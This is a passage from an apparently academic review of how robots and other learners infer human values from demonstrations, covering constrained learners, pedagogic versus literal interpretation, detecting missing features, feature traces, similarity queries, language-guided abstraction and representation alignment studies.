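The learner with two preference features avoids the area around both stars. Its score of 7.20 is 90% of 8.00, as we would expect if it collected pluses instead. The learner with six features also avoids the area around both pluses, which leaves it little to collect except the dots.

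The scores near zero come from a teacher who keeps showing the learner the way to a star, even though the learner won't go there. This is a weak baseline, because a teacher who knew nothing about the learner but demonstrated a mixture of stars and pluses might have done much better than 0.01.

Even with the best teaching, the last learner falls 6.70 short of the first. If its preferences are safety rules, keeping them means accepting this shortfall, but if they are design mistakes, the teacher has adapted to a fault that someone should fix.

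Demonstrations that suit one learner may mislead another. If engineers later train an unconstrained robot on the recordings of (0.1, 0.9), it will spend most of its time on pluses and earn 0.91 instead of a possible 1. A talk at CogSci 2026, the cognitive science conference, described a similar practice in science teaching, where teachers present Bohr's model of the atom although they know it isn't quite accurate. Its theory predicts that when learners have a limited ability to revise their beliefs, teachers will do this to bring them as close as possible to the right concept. A student can later learn that the model was a simplification, but a recorded demonstration has no indication that it was made for a particular learner unless someone adds a label.

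### Finding out what the learner will accept

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than ignore them. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore have the teacher work in rounds, giving a demonstration, seeing how the learner then behaves, and using that to choose the next one. They propose two ways of making this choice.

AdAware-Vol tracks the set of policies the learner might accept and removes some after each round. In the simplified grid, the teacher first demonstrates (1, 0) and the learner responds with (0.1, 0). The teacher can now rule out every policy with a star share above 0.1. If the learner accepted such a policy, it would also accept any mixture of that policy and its own response, and some of those mixtures would have been closer to the demonstration. The best remaining policy is (0.1, 0.9). The teacher demonstrates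 it, the learner matches it, and teaching ends after two rounds.

In AdAware-Lin, the teacher starts from the learner's latest behaviour, without keeping a map, and aims a little further in the direction of the reward weights, so each demonstration requires a modest improvement. In the simplified grid, if she goes as far in that direction as any policy can, the learner's reward rises from 0.10 to 0.48, 0.69 and 0.79 over the next three rounds, and keeps approaching 0.91.

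When AdAware-Vol stops, the learner's reward is guaranteed to be within a chosen tolerance ε of the best its constraints allow. If the constraints are m linear inequalities on d reward features, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to m^d, which can be large when there are many features. AdAware-Lin improves the learner in every round and eventually brings it within 2ε of the best, provided that a step of at least some fixed size is possible whenever the learner is more than ε short of the best.

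Both guarantees also assume that the learner always picks the nearest policy it accepts, that its constraints stay the same, and that a mixture of two acceptable policies is acceptable. The teacher must also observe the learner's feature expectations exactly and know the true reward weights, and a human teacher does neither.

In simulations, the learner could only approximate the nearest policy. Both methods still did nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints from the start, and better than teachers who ignored the constraints or cautiously assumed all six preferences applied. AdAware-Vol's results got slightly worse after the third round because the learner's approximations caused errors in the teacher's map.

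### Learners that misjudge the teacher

Methods like these rely on the teacher and the learner each having a roughly accurate model of the other. Milli and Dragan examined what happens when the learner's model of the teacher is wrong. They call a robot *literal* if it assumes the person is only doing the task, and *pedagogic* if it assumes the person is trying to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) had proposed pedagogic robots, which can learn more from each demonstration than literal ones when the person is in fact teaching.

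In the grass example, a pedagogic robot that sees someone on the pavement becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were open. The table gives each robot's average squared error, where the error is the difference between the probability it gives to "the grass is open" and the truth (1 if open, 0 if not).

| What the person does | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
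|---|---|---|
| Shows whether the grass is open | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Only gets across | 0.17 | 0.25 |

A robot that takes demonstrations literally, as ordinary behavior, is too cautious when the person is in fact teaching, though it still favors the right conclusion. The pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching, and when that assumption is wrong it is sometimes certain of something false.

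Milli and Dragan prove that the ranking holds in every game where both players receive the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. Then

U(shows, pedagogic) ≥ U(shows, literal) ≥ U(does, literal) ≥ U(does, pedagogic).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it is built to learn from. The middle step assumes that a literal robot does at least as well with a person who is teaching as with one who isn't. So a literal robot with a person who is teaching never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't.

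The researchers then tested both robots on the data from the tile game. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who were only doing the task. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that not everyone teaches when asked to. The teaching model was a better description than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people in the showing group.

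But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a more accurate model, in which people mix showing and doing, made no difference. Milli and Dragan also point out that a model that predicts behaviour better can still be worse for inferring rewards, as one of Shah and colleagues' networks was.

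Ham and colleagues (2025) found one such departure in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, where they asked people to teach short patterns by designing necklaces that contained them. The necklaces were simpler than the standard model of teaching predicted, but that model still did better than one in which teachers favour simple examples without thinking about the learner. So people do take the learner into account, but a robot that expects them to follow the standard model exactly will infer too much from their choices.

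### Teachers who misjudge the learner

Teachers also misjudge learners. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that people may find it easier to perform a complicated robot task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires them to consider how the robot learns.

*When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) found that people can fail to choose suitable examples even when the task is simple and the learner is human. Twenty people saw a machine that lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it, wherever the other three blocks are. Each person produced examples for someone who knew nothing about the machine, and ten new people then learned from each set. The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average, although three would have met the requirement. Their average confidence that a learner would understand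 was 6.05 out of 7.

Only half of the 200 learners could then predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake in 31 combinations of blocks. Some had considered explanations that the teachers probably never imagined, for example that the blocks had to spell an English word or stand a certain distance apart.

The researchers used a simulated learner to test whether the examples were at fault. When it considered only 30 simple rules about which blocks were needed, the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers were enough to identify the right rule. When it considered 120 rules, including more complicated ones like "B together with either E or C", only five teachers' examples were enough. Most teachers had therefore chosen good examples for a learner who considers only a few simple rules, but the real learners considered more.

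A second experiment supports this explanation. Another 200 people first learned about two other machines that also depended on which blocks were on top, then saw the same examples. The share who described the rule correctly rose from 52% to 75%, and the number who gave the wrong kind of explanation fell from 45 to 7.

The woman at the desk could make the same mistake. Two detours around the laptop seem enough to her because she is considering only a few possible reasons for them. The robot may also be considering reasons that involve the edge of the desk, the position of the lamp or the time of day. People seem to attribute their own views to machines. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021), people predicted an AI classifier's labels. Without explanations, they tended to assume its labels would match their own, especially when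 they knew the categories well. Explanations chosen using a model of the person's beliefs made their predictions more accurate.

Language models can also teach, and they may have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task from research on human teaching to test whether these models reason about what a learner knows or rely on simpler rules of thumb.

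### Feedback, caution and a shorter list of explanations

Milli and Dragan respond to these errors by keeping the robot simple. A robot that interprets every demonstration literally is easier for people to understand, and it loses little when they don't teach. Results from the tile game suggest also asking people to show the task, since a literal algorithm learned more from those who did. But in both analyses of that game, the learner could not mistake a safe tile for a desirable one. Without such a limit, a literal robot would need some other way to recognise when an action is meant as a gesture, such as a button the person presses when she is making a point.

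Feedback from the learner can help correct the teacher's errors about what the learner believes. The teachers in the block experiment never saw what their learners believed. One guess about spelling a word would have shown them which example to add. A robot could give such feedback by carrying a mug across a rearranged desk after each lesson while the woman watches. However, Aboody and colleagues cite a study in which college students tutored younger pupils about the circulatory system for up to two hours. The tutors tended to overestimate how much the pupils knew, even though they could ask as many questions as they liked. Feedback helps only if it exposes the misunderstanding, so the robot should practise on desks where the explanations it is still considering for the woman's demonstrations lead to different routes.

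Designers can also shorten the learner's list of explanations, as in the second block experiment. A robot that considers only the laptop, the tilt and the distance needs few demonstrations, and the woman can easily anticipate its mistakes. But a shorter list is more likely to omit her real reason, and even carefully chosen demonstrations can't add a feature that the list lacks.

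## Can the teacher give the learner the features it lacks?

Someone has to notice that a feature is missing before anyone can give it to the robot. The woman at the desk may not notice, because she can't see which features the robot uses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways a robot could detect from her behaviour that a feature is missing.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

Most IRL methods allow for some error by the teacher. A common assumption is that she chooses a course of action ξ with probability

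P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β w · φ(ξ)),

where φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of ξ, w lists the weights, and β measures how closely her behaviour follows the reward. At β = 0 she acts at random, and at a very high β she almost always does what is best. Researchers usually fix β in advance. In their 2020 paper on robot-arm demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with the weights:

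P(w, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | w, β) P(w, β).

The researchers keep the weight vector w at length 1, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, probability moves towards those weights and a high β. If none does, probability moves towards a low β whatever the weights, which suggests that the robot lacks a feature. They call β the robot's *situational confidence*.

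For the robot that measures only how near the mug is to its goal, the straight route scores 1.26 and the detour 0.81. Suppose the robot assumes she wants the mug near the goal, and considers β = 10 and β = 0 equally likely. With β = 10 she would take the straight route 99% of the time, and with β = 0 half the time. After she takes the detour, the robot's probability for β = 10 falls from 50% to 2%.

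The robot can then stop and ask for help, or ignore the input. It can also plan with its updated probabilities, which means it learns less from input it can't explain. When β is close to 0, all sets of weights predict the demonstration about equally well, so the robot's beliefs about the weights hardly change.

To test this, the researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee over a laptop, from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

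| What people tried to do | Did the robot have that feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights, with low confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident "avoid the laptop"; from others, no clear weights |
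| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The first two rows show the method's intended results, and the last two show how it can fail. In the third, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot had an explanation that fit well but was wrong. In the fourth, the robot's measure rated it best to lower the cup to the table immediately and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, and the robot treated this as carelessness.

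Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Calculating all the probabilities would take too long, so the robot compares the actual push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β ≈ k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of components in the push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Suppose the robot tracks only the cup's height, and someone twists the cup upright. The twist may also lower the cup a little, but a gentle downward push would have done that with less effort, so the difference in the formula is large and β is low. The robot then scales the change in its weights by the probability that its features explain the push.

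In a user study, another 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour closer to what they had asked for than assuming a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. People also reported that the robot with the estimated β made fewer unwanted changes to other parts of the task. They did not rate it as better at completing the task, as one would expect, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning something wrong but still does not learn what the person wanted.

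### A missing feature or a careless teacher?

A low β can mean that the teacher cares about something the robot doesn't measure, that she was careless, or that the formula for how people choose is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong formula from a missing feature. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) adds the case of a feature that the robot has but learned badly. If the robot measures tilt accurately only near the shelf, it needs more examples of tilt rather than a new feature.

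More demonstrations help to some extent, because carelessness should vary from one attempt to the next, whereas a detour around a laptop should recur whenever the laptop is there. But a robot correcting its behaviour in the middle of a task has only a push or two to learn from.

The robot can also make the opposite error and accept a false explanation that fits well. This becomes more likely as it considers more explanations. The distance-only robot lost confidence because it assumed that the woman wanted the mug near its goal. If it also allowed a negative weight, it could conclude that she likes to keep the mug away from the goal, and with β = 10 this would predict her detour 99% of the time. A large neural network can fit far stranger explanations. This detection method therefore works best with short, fixed lists of features, which most current robot systems no longer use. Varied demonstrations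 are the main remedy, since a false explanation is less likely to fit all of them.

For neural networks, Bobu and Peng describe a different test, which is to train several copies of the network and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can reveal that a situation is unfamiliar, but it seems less suited to finding a missing feature, because copies that all lack a measurement of tilt may still agree about a tipped mug.

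### Which feature to teach first

Suppose that the teacher knows what the learner lacks and can supply it, but only one feature at a time. Haug and colleagues propose to choose by teaching risk, their measure of how much of the true reward depends on what the learner can't see. In each round:

1. The teacher calculates, for every feature she could teach, what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it.
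2. She gives the learner the feature that lowers the risk most. Mathematically, this adds a row to the worldview matrix A. In practice, it could mean installing a sensor.
3. She demonstrates the task.
4. The learner looks for a policy that matches her feature expectations in its enlarged worldview.

The algorithm is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best next step without planning further ahead. In the five-cell corridor, where the learner begins with only the middle cell, the two end cells have the largest weights. Teaching either of them lowers the risk from 1 to 0.775, while teaching cell 2 or cell 4 would lower it only to 0.949. The algorithm therefore starts with an end cell, say cell 5. The table shows each step until the algorithm finishes, along with the most the learner could lose if it perfectly matched a demonstration of the best policy.

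| Cells the learner has | Teaching risk | Largest loss that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.41 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.775 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.447 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.316 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 |

One new feature removes the loss, although the risk is still high. Any of the four missing cells would have been enough, because with that cell and the middle cell as features, the learner can match the demonstration only by copying it. The corridor is too small for the order of teaching to matter, so the algorithm needs a larger test.

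Haug and colleagues ran 100 experiments in the same kind of 20-by-20 grids they used to test teaching risk, each with 70 randomly generated features the teacher could teach. Learners performed significantly better when the teacher chose features by teaching risk than when it chose at random. A third teacher, which simulated the learner's performance with each remaining feature and picked the best, got slightly better results still. But simulation took much longer, since the first choice alone requires 70 simulated learners. It also requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm, because two learners can match the same demonstration and still behave very differently.

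In smaller grids with a few very good cells and a few obstacles, the algorithm usually began with one of those cells. This is reassuring but follows closely from the definition of teaching risk.

### Why not just state the reward?

Haug and colleagues raise the objection that their algorithm needs the teacher's weights, and that a teacher who knows those could state the reward function instead. If she could teach any feature, she could choose one that equals the true reward, and the risk would fall to zero in one round.

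They reply that she can teach only certain features. An engineer is limited by budget and by the sensors available, and a human learner needs features that are simple enough to understand. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. No sensor on the market measures how happy the woman is with the way a robot carries her mug, and telling the robot that "level" has a weight of 2/3 is useless if it can't measure tilt.

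The reply leaves out how the teacher would know the weights, but in the simplest case she doesn't need to know them. Suppose the learner's worldview only drops some of her features, and she can restore them one at a time. Restoring feature i changes the risk from ρ to √(ρ² − wᵢ²), so the greedy choice is always the missing feature with the largest weight in absolute value. She only has to say which missing feature matters most to her, and people can often do that even when they can't give a number for any of the weights. If the available features are blends of the ones she cares about, however, the best choice depends on the actual weights.

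The teacher also has to know which features the robot lacks, and somebody has to turn the features she names into something the robot can compute. The algorithm leaves out this second step because it treats each feature as ready to install.

### Teaching a feature by moving along it

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) developed a way for people to teach a robot a feature by moving its arm in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. When a correction makes the robot's confidence fall below a threshold, the robot prompts the person for *feature traces*, in which she guides the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "too close to the laptop", the woman starts with the mug above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights.

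A neural network then learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. For any two states in a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assume that a person ranks state s above state s′ with probability

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)),

and train the network to make the recorded rankings as probable as possible. They also train it to give all the starting states similar values, and likewise all the final states. This yields a lot of information from a little teaching. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in one experiment, contain 7,410 pairs of states in a known order and another 90 pairs that should be about equal.

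The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the correction it couldn't explain earlier to adjust that weight. The robot learns what "close to the laptop" means from the traces, and it learns that the woman minds from her correction.

The researchers compared this with a version of IRL in which a neural network learns the reward directly from demonstrations. Both methods started with the features the robot already had. Theirs then got ten traces, and IRL got ten demonstrations, which were longer, averaging 61 states. In three tasks on a real robot arm, the traces led to a more accurate reward function. Unlike demonstrations, which mostly pass through good states, traces include bad states such as a mug directly above a laptop. The researchers note that IRL might do as well with many more demonstrations.

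They then asked 12 people new to the method to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The resulting features were much better than an untrained network, and their errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers taught (p = 0.096). In a study this small, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The newcomers' features still gave a more accurate reward than IRL with expert demonstrations on the real robot.

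Demonstrating ten short movements takes modest effort, and the robot can reuse the feature it learns. However, most of the 12 people had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. In a real home, the woman would have to work out for herself which features the robot lacked. She might also find it hard to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort.

Traces can't replace a sensor either. The robot already recorded its hand's angle and the positions of its joints and the objects. The network learned a new function of those measurements. It had trouble when it received positions and angles together, because it picked up coincidental links between them, so the researchers had to train it on only one or the other. In the mug example, someone would have to tell the network that tilt depends on angles, which is part of what the woman was supposed to teach.

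A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), applies the same idea before anything has gone wrong. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates the whole task so that the robot can learn how to weigh the features.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into separate features. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show a person three movements of a robot arm and ask an easier question, which is which two are most alike. If the person picks two routes that pass on opposite sides of a laptop, they reveal, without saying so, that distance from the laptop matters more to them than which side the arm passes on.

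A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and training adjusts the network so that similar movements have similar lists. Let d be the squared distance between two lists. If a person judges A and P alike and N different, the training penalty is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0).

The penalty is zero once the distance from A to N exceeds the distance from A to P by at least a margin α. Since A and P are interchangeable in the question, the researchers add a second penalty with the two swapped.

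The robot can't tell from these answers whether the woman wants the mug near the laptop or away from it. It learns that afterwards, by asking which of two movements she prefers. One person may want an empty mug kept near the laptop to save space, and another may want a full one kept away from it, but the robot can use the same features to learn both preferences.

In simulations, the method needed a lot of data. The harder task described each movement with 2,037 numbers, but only four underlying features mattered. With 100 answers, the learned features were about as useful for predicting preferences as those of an untrained network. With 1,000, they were better than all the alternatives the researchers tried. One of these alternatives, learning the features from people's preferences, often did worse than leaving the network untrained, apparently because it picked up coincidences in the data.

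Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. The features learned from their pooled answers were about twice as good as an untrained network's at predicting the two true features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. They also improved predictions of what each person preferred, though by much less than in the simulations (p = 0.025). The benefit to a person was nearly the same when the researchers left out that person's own similarity answers, so a new user might not have to answer any.

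An untrained network is a weak baseline, although it was the strongest realistic alternative in the simulations. The researchers also described the two features to participants beforehand, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can uncover a feature nobody has mentioned. Some participants found the questions hard to answer when the movements differed in both features. If two routes are equally far from the laptop and a third is at the same height as one of them, the answer depends on which feature the person considers more important, so the answers may not be as independent of preferences as the method assumes.

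### Telling the learner what to attend to

It takes less effort to say what matters than to demonstrate it. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, use a language model to turn a short description of a task into a choice of features:

1. Software identifies the objects in the camera image and describes them in words.
2. A language model, here GPT-4, reads the task description and decides for each type of object and each colour whether it is relevant.
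3. The software blanks out everything else in the image.
4. The robot learns by behavioural cloning from the images that remain.

A language model can help with a different problem from the one traces solve, where the robot's camera already records more than enough and the robot has to find the relevant part from few demonstrations. If someone asks for "something to drink water out of", the language model can pick out the bowls and pans among dozens of kinds of object, so the robot doesn't have to work this out from examples.

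In 13 simulated tasks with 10 to 50 demonstrations each, robots that learned from the reduced images succeeded more often than ordinary behavioural clones. They did about as well as robots whose features people had chosen by hand. The 18 people in that comparison took significantly less time to correct the language model's list than to write their own (p < 0.001), and using the list uncorrected took no time. The method also worked better with new colours, extra objects and instructions that were not in the training data. For instance, robots trained to fetch a tomato or an apple could respond to a request for fruit.

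In the simulator, the software received perfect information about which objects were present. On a real four-legged robot, which learned each of two tasks from one demonstration, most failures came from errors in describing the objects. The method also assumes that the relevant features are visible and easy to put into words. Peng and colleagues mention relative position as a feature that may not meet this assumption, and the exact tilt of a mug seems at least as difficult.

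A more serious problem is that the robot now depends on the language model to select what is relevant. If the woman asks the robot to carry the mug across the desk, the model may keep the mug and the destination but blank out the laptop, and the robot would then lose a feature that its camera had recorded.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by looking for changes in behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain. Suppose the woman takes a detour when the laptop is on the desk and goes straight across when it isn't. With the laptop blanked out, the two scenes look the same, yet her movements differ. The software then asks the language model what preference could account for the difference, and how likely each answer is. If one answer, such as "avoid electronics", is clearly the most likely, the software uses it to choose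 the features again; otherwise, the robot asks her.

The software decides whether an answer stands out by calculating the entropy of the answers' probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when they are evenly spread. The entropy is 0.33 for two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 0.69 for two equally likely answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would ask only in the second case. The researchers report that the method captured people's preferences in simulated tasks, a user study and tests on a real robot.

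The robot's question to the woman is an important safeguard, but the robot asks it only when the language model is uncertain. A confidently wrong model would not trigger the question, and neither would a habit that never changes, such as keeping the mug level.

In research from 2026, the person does more to check the features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, where a language model can supply the candidate features, and in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot asks the person questions or requests new demonstrations. A bad suggestion then requires another answer or demonstration from her instead of silently changing what the robot learns.

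These methods should improve with better language models, since the two systems from 2024 relied on GPT-4. A newer model is more likely to infer that coffee is bad for laptops and that people like their mugs upright. It can infer these things because they hold for most people and most desks. It has no similar basis for inferring that this particular mug is an heirloom, and unless the woman mentions it, nothing would prompt the robot to ask.

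## Does a more human-like representation help a machine learn values?

Teaching a robot one feature at a time works only for features that someone thinks to teach. Some researchers therefore try to make a machine's whole representation more like a person's, hoping it will then include the features no one thought to teach. To test whether this helps, they first need to measure how closely two representations match.

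### Comparing judgments of similarity

Researchers can't observe a person's representation directly, so they ask the person to judge how similar items are. They compare these judgments with the machine's judgments of the same items and call the degree of agreement *representation alignment*.

Suppose the woman's desk holds a laptop 15 mm thick, a letter of negligible thickness and a coaster 5 mm thick. She thinks about how badly coffee would damage each, which we can score as 1, 0.9 and 0. The robot records only thickness. We define the similarity of two objects as 1 minus the ratio of their difference to the largest difference between any two objects on the desk.

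| Pair | Similarity for the woman | Similarity for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop and letter | 0.9 | 0 |
| Laptop and coaster | 0 | 0.33 |
| Letter and coaster | 0.1 | 0.67 |

A common measure of alignment is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both sides put the pairs in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. For n pairs whose ranks differ by d, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). From top to bottom, the woman ranks the pairs first, third and second, and the robot ranks them third, second and first. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

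The disagreement matters once the robot has to generalise. Suppose she rates a spill on the laptop 0 out of 100 and a spill on the coaster 100, and the robot has to guess her rating for the letter. A simple learner averages the known ratings, weighted by similarity. It would guess 10 using her similarity judgments but 100 using the robot's, as if the letter were another coaster.

Rank correlation ignores how large the similarities are. A machine with similarities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 for the three pairs would score a perfect 1 but would predict about 50 for the letter.

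Another measure is how often a neural network and a person pick the same item as the odd one out of three. On the desk, the woman would pick the coaster and the robot the laptop. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to images in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. Among models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, larger models classified images more accurately but did not consistently agree better with people. So better performance at a task doesn't reliably make a representation more human-like.

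### Recovering one representation from another

In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues propose a different measure for robots, which is how easily one could reconstruct the person's representation from the robot's:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

Here o_R and o_H are the robot's and the human's observations of the same events, and φ_R and φ_H turn these observations into representations. F is a matrix that converts the robot's representation into an estimate of the human's. The formula adds up the squared errors of this estimate over all possible sequences of states, using the F that makes the sum smallest. The last term adds a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's representation.

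The measure serves four aims:

1. The representation should include everything relevant to the task, which keeps the error small.
2. It should leave out what is irrelevant, which the charge for size encourages.
3. Learning it should take little human time and effort. F can only add and rescale, because a more complicated conversion could take many examples to learn.
4. People should be able to understand it. The formula has no term for this, but a robot that can estimate the person's representation can show her examples labelled with its estimates.

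For the robot that records only thickness, the best conversion multiplies thickness by 0.06, which leaves a total squared error of 0.91. If the robot also records damage, F can ignore thickness and the error is zero. With λ = 0.1, the two robots score −1.01 and −0.2, so the second is clearly better. But if the second robot compares objects by straight-line distance, with thickness in millimetres, the large thickness numbers outweigh the damage scores. It then ranks similarity in the same order as the first robot, and the correlation is still −0.5. Adding damage lowers the recovery error, which depends on what a representation contains, but doesn't change the correlation, which depends on what the representation emphasises.

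Unlike teaching risk, recovery error can be calculated without knowing the person's reward weights, but it can also count harmless gaps in the robot's representation. For example, the robot whose "carefulness" reading adds "level" to "clear" has a teaching risk of zero, but its recovery error is above zero because it can't recover the two features separately.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no one has a full record of a person's representation. Bobu and colleagues conclude that better alignment always takes more human effort, which designers can choose to put into varied demonstrations, defining features, or training exercises that help a network learn the right features.

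The review found only a few studies that measured alignment. In one, a network trained on both human data and automatic exercises was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, features taught individually had a third of the error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the features were noisy.

### Why better alignment should improve guesses

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether alignment helps a machine learn human judgments. They begin with a mathematical argument about a learner that uses Gaussian process regression, a method that guesses the rating of a new action from its similarity to actions already rated. Let K hold the similarities among the rated actions, K* the similarities between rated and new actions, and y the ratings. The learner's guesses are then

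ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

If the learner's similarities differ from the teacher's, it will generally make different guesses than it would using hers. Suppose two actions rated y₁ and y₂ have similarity c to each other, a new action has similarity c* to both, and every action has similarity 1 to itself. The guess for the new action is then c*(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c).

Suppose the ratings are −3 and −1, c* is 0.6 and c is 0.2, so the guess is −2. A learner that puts c* at 0.4 guesses −1.33, an error of 0.67. A learner that puts c at 0.4 guesses −1.71, an error of 0.29. A larger mistake about either similarity gives a larger error, but mistakes about c*, the similarity between old and new actions, matter more.

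Wynn and colleagues extend the argument to any number of actions, but they assume that every new action is equally similar to every rated one. The learner then makes the same guess for all new actions, so it can't choose between them, as it would need to in practice. They also measure error against guesses based on the teacher's similarity judgments, not against her actual ratings. If her sense of similarity is a poor guide to her values, copying it won't help the learner much.

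The researchers first tried this in simulation, calculating similarities from the ratings themselves and then corrupting those similarities by varying amounts. Learners did worse as the corruption increased. Below a certain level of alignment, they did worse than a learner that ignored similarity.

### Fifty actions and ten kinds of judgment

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for coffee at a café. They recruited 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were and another 200 to rate the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and enjoyability. For each scale, the learner's target was the average of 20 people's ratings. The researchers also obtained similarities from 20 language models.

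Each learner used one model's similarities, which stayed fixed. The experiment had two phases:

1. The learner could choose from 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps it received ten options, picked one, saw the human rating with a little noise added, and updated its guesses.
2. It then chose among the other 25 actions without receiving any more ratings.

The learner therefore gets feedback on its own choices rather than demonstrations. The experiment tests whether it can extend human judgments to new cases, which any value learner has to do. It does not test the earlier step of inferring a person's values from their behaviour.

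The table shows the Spearman correlation between a model's alignment with people and how well the learner did. If alignment helps, the correlation should be positive for average rating and negative for choices rated below 50.

| Judgment | Average rating, while learning | Choices rated below 50, while learning | Average rating, new actions | Choices rated below 50, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
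| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

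With new actions, better alignment correlated with better choices for nine of the ten judgments. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people vary so much in what they find hard. As the theory predicts, the similarities between the two sets of actions mattered most. When the researchers measured alignment using only those similarities, its correlation with the average morality rating rose to 0.77.

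The evidence that alignment makes the learning itself safer is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, learners with better aligned similarities made slightly more choices rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues explain that many of these choices were just below the cutoff and far fewer were close to 0. The results were more favorable when the researchers measured alignment only on the similarities among the 25 actions available in the first phase, which are the only similarities the learner can use during that phase. By this measure, low-rated choices fell with better alignment for nine judgments and stayed level for integrity, but the correlations were small, between 0.00 and −0.31.

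The models' own alignment scores ranged only from 0.06 to 0.40, so the results don't show what happens when a model agrees closely with people. The paper also reports p-values below 0.0001 for almost all the correlations. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.13 can't reach that level, so the calculation probably counts repeated runs of the same model as separate observations. Repeated runs make each model's score more precise, but they don't increase the number of models being compared.

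### Does alignment cause the improvement?

The 20 models also differ in size, training data and much else. A model trained on more text might both match people's similarity judgments better and contain more information about right and wrong, without one causing the other. To test whether the match itself helps, the researchers gradually moved the similarities from each embedding model (a model that turns text into lists of numbers) towards the human ones. Every learner improved, and since nothing else about the learners changed, this is good evidence that the closer match caused the improvement.

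However, people's similarity judgments may already partly reflect their moral judgments. Someone may find stealing a quarter similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver because both seem wrong. Moving a model's similarities towards the human ones would then also give the learner information about the ratings it is supposed to predict. This benefit might not extend to human-like representations in general, such as those of a vision model that groups animals the way people do.

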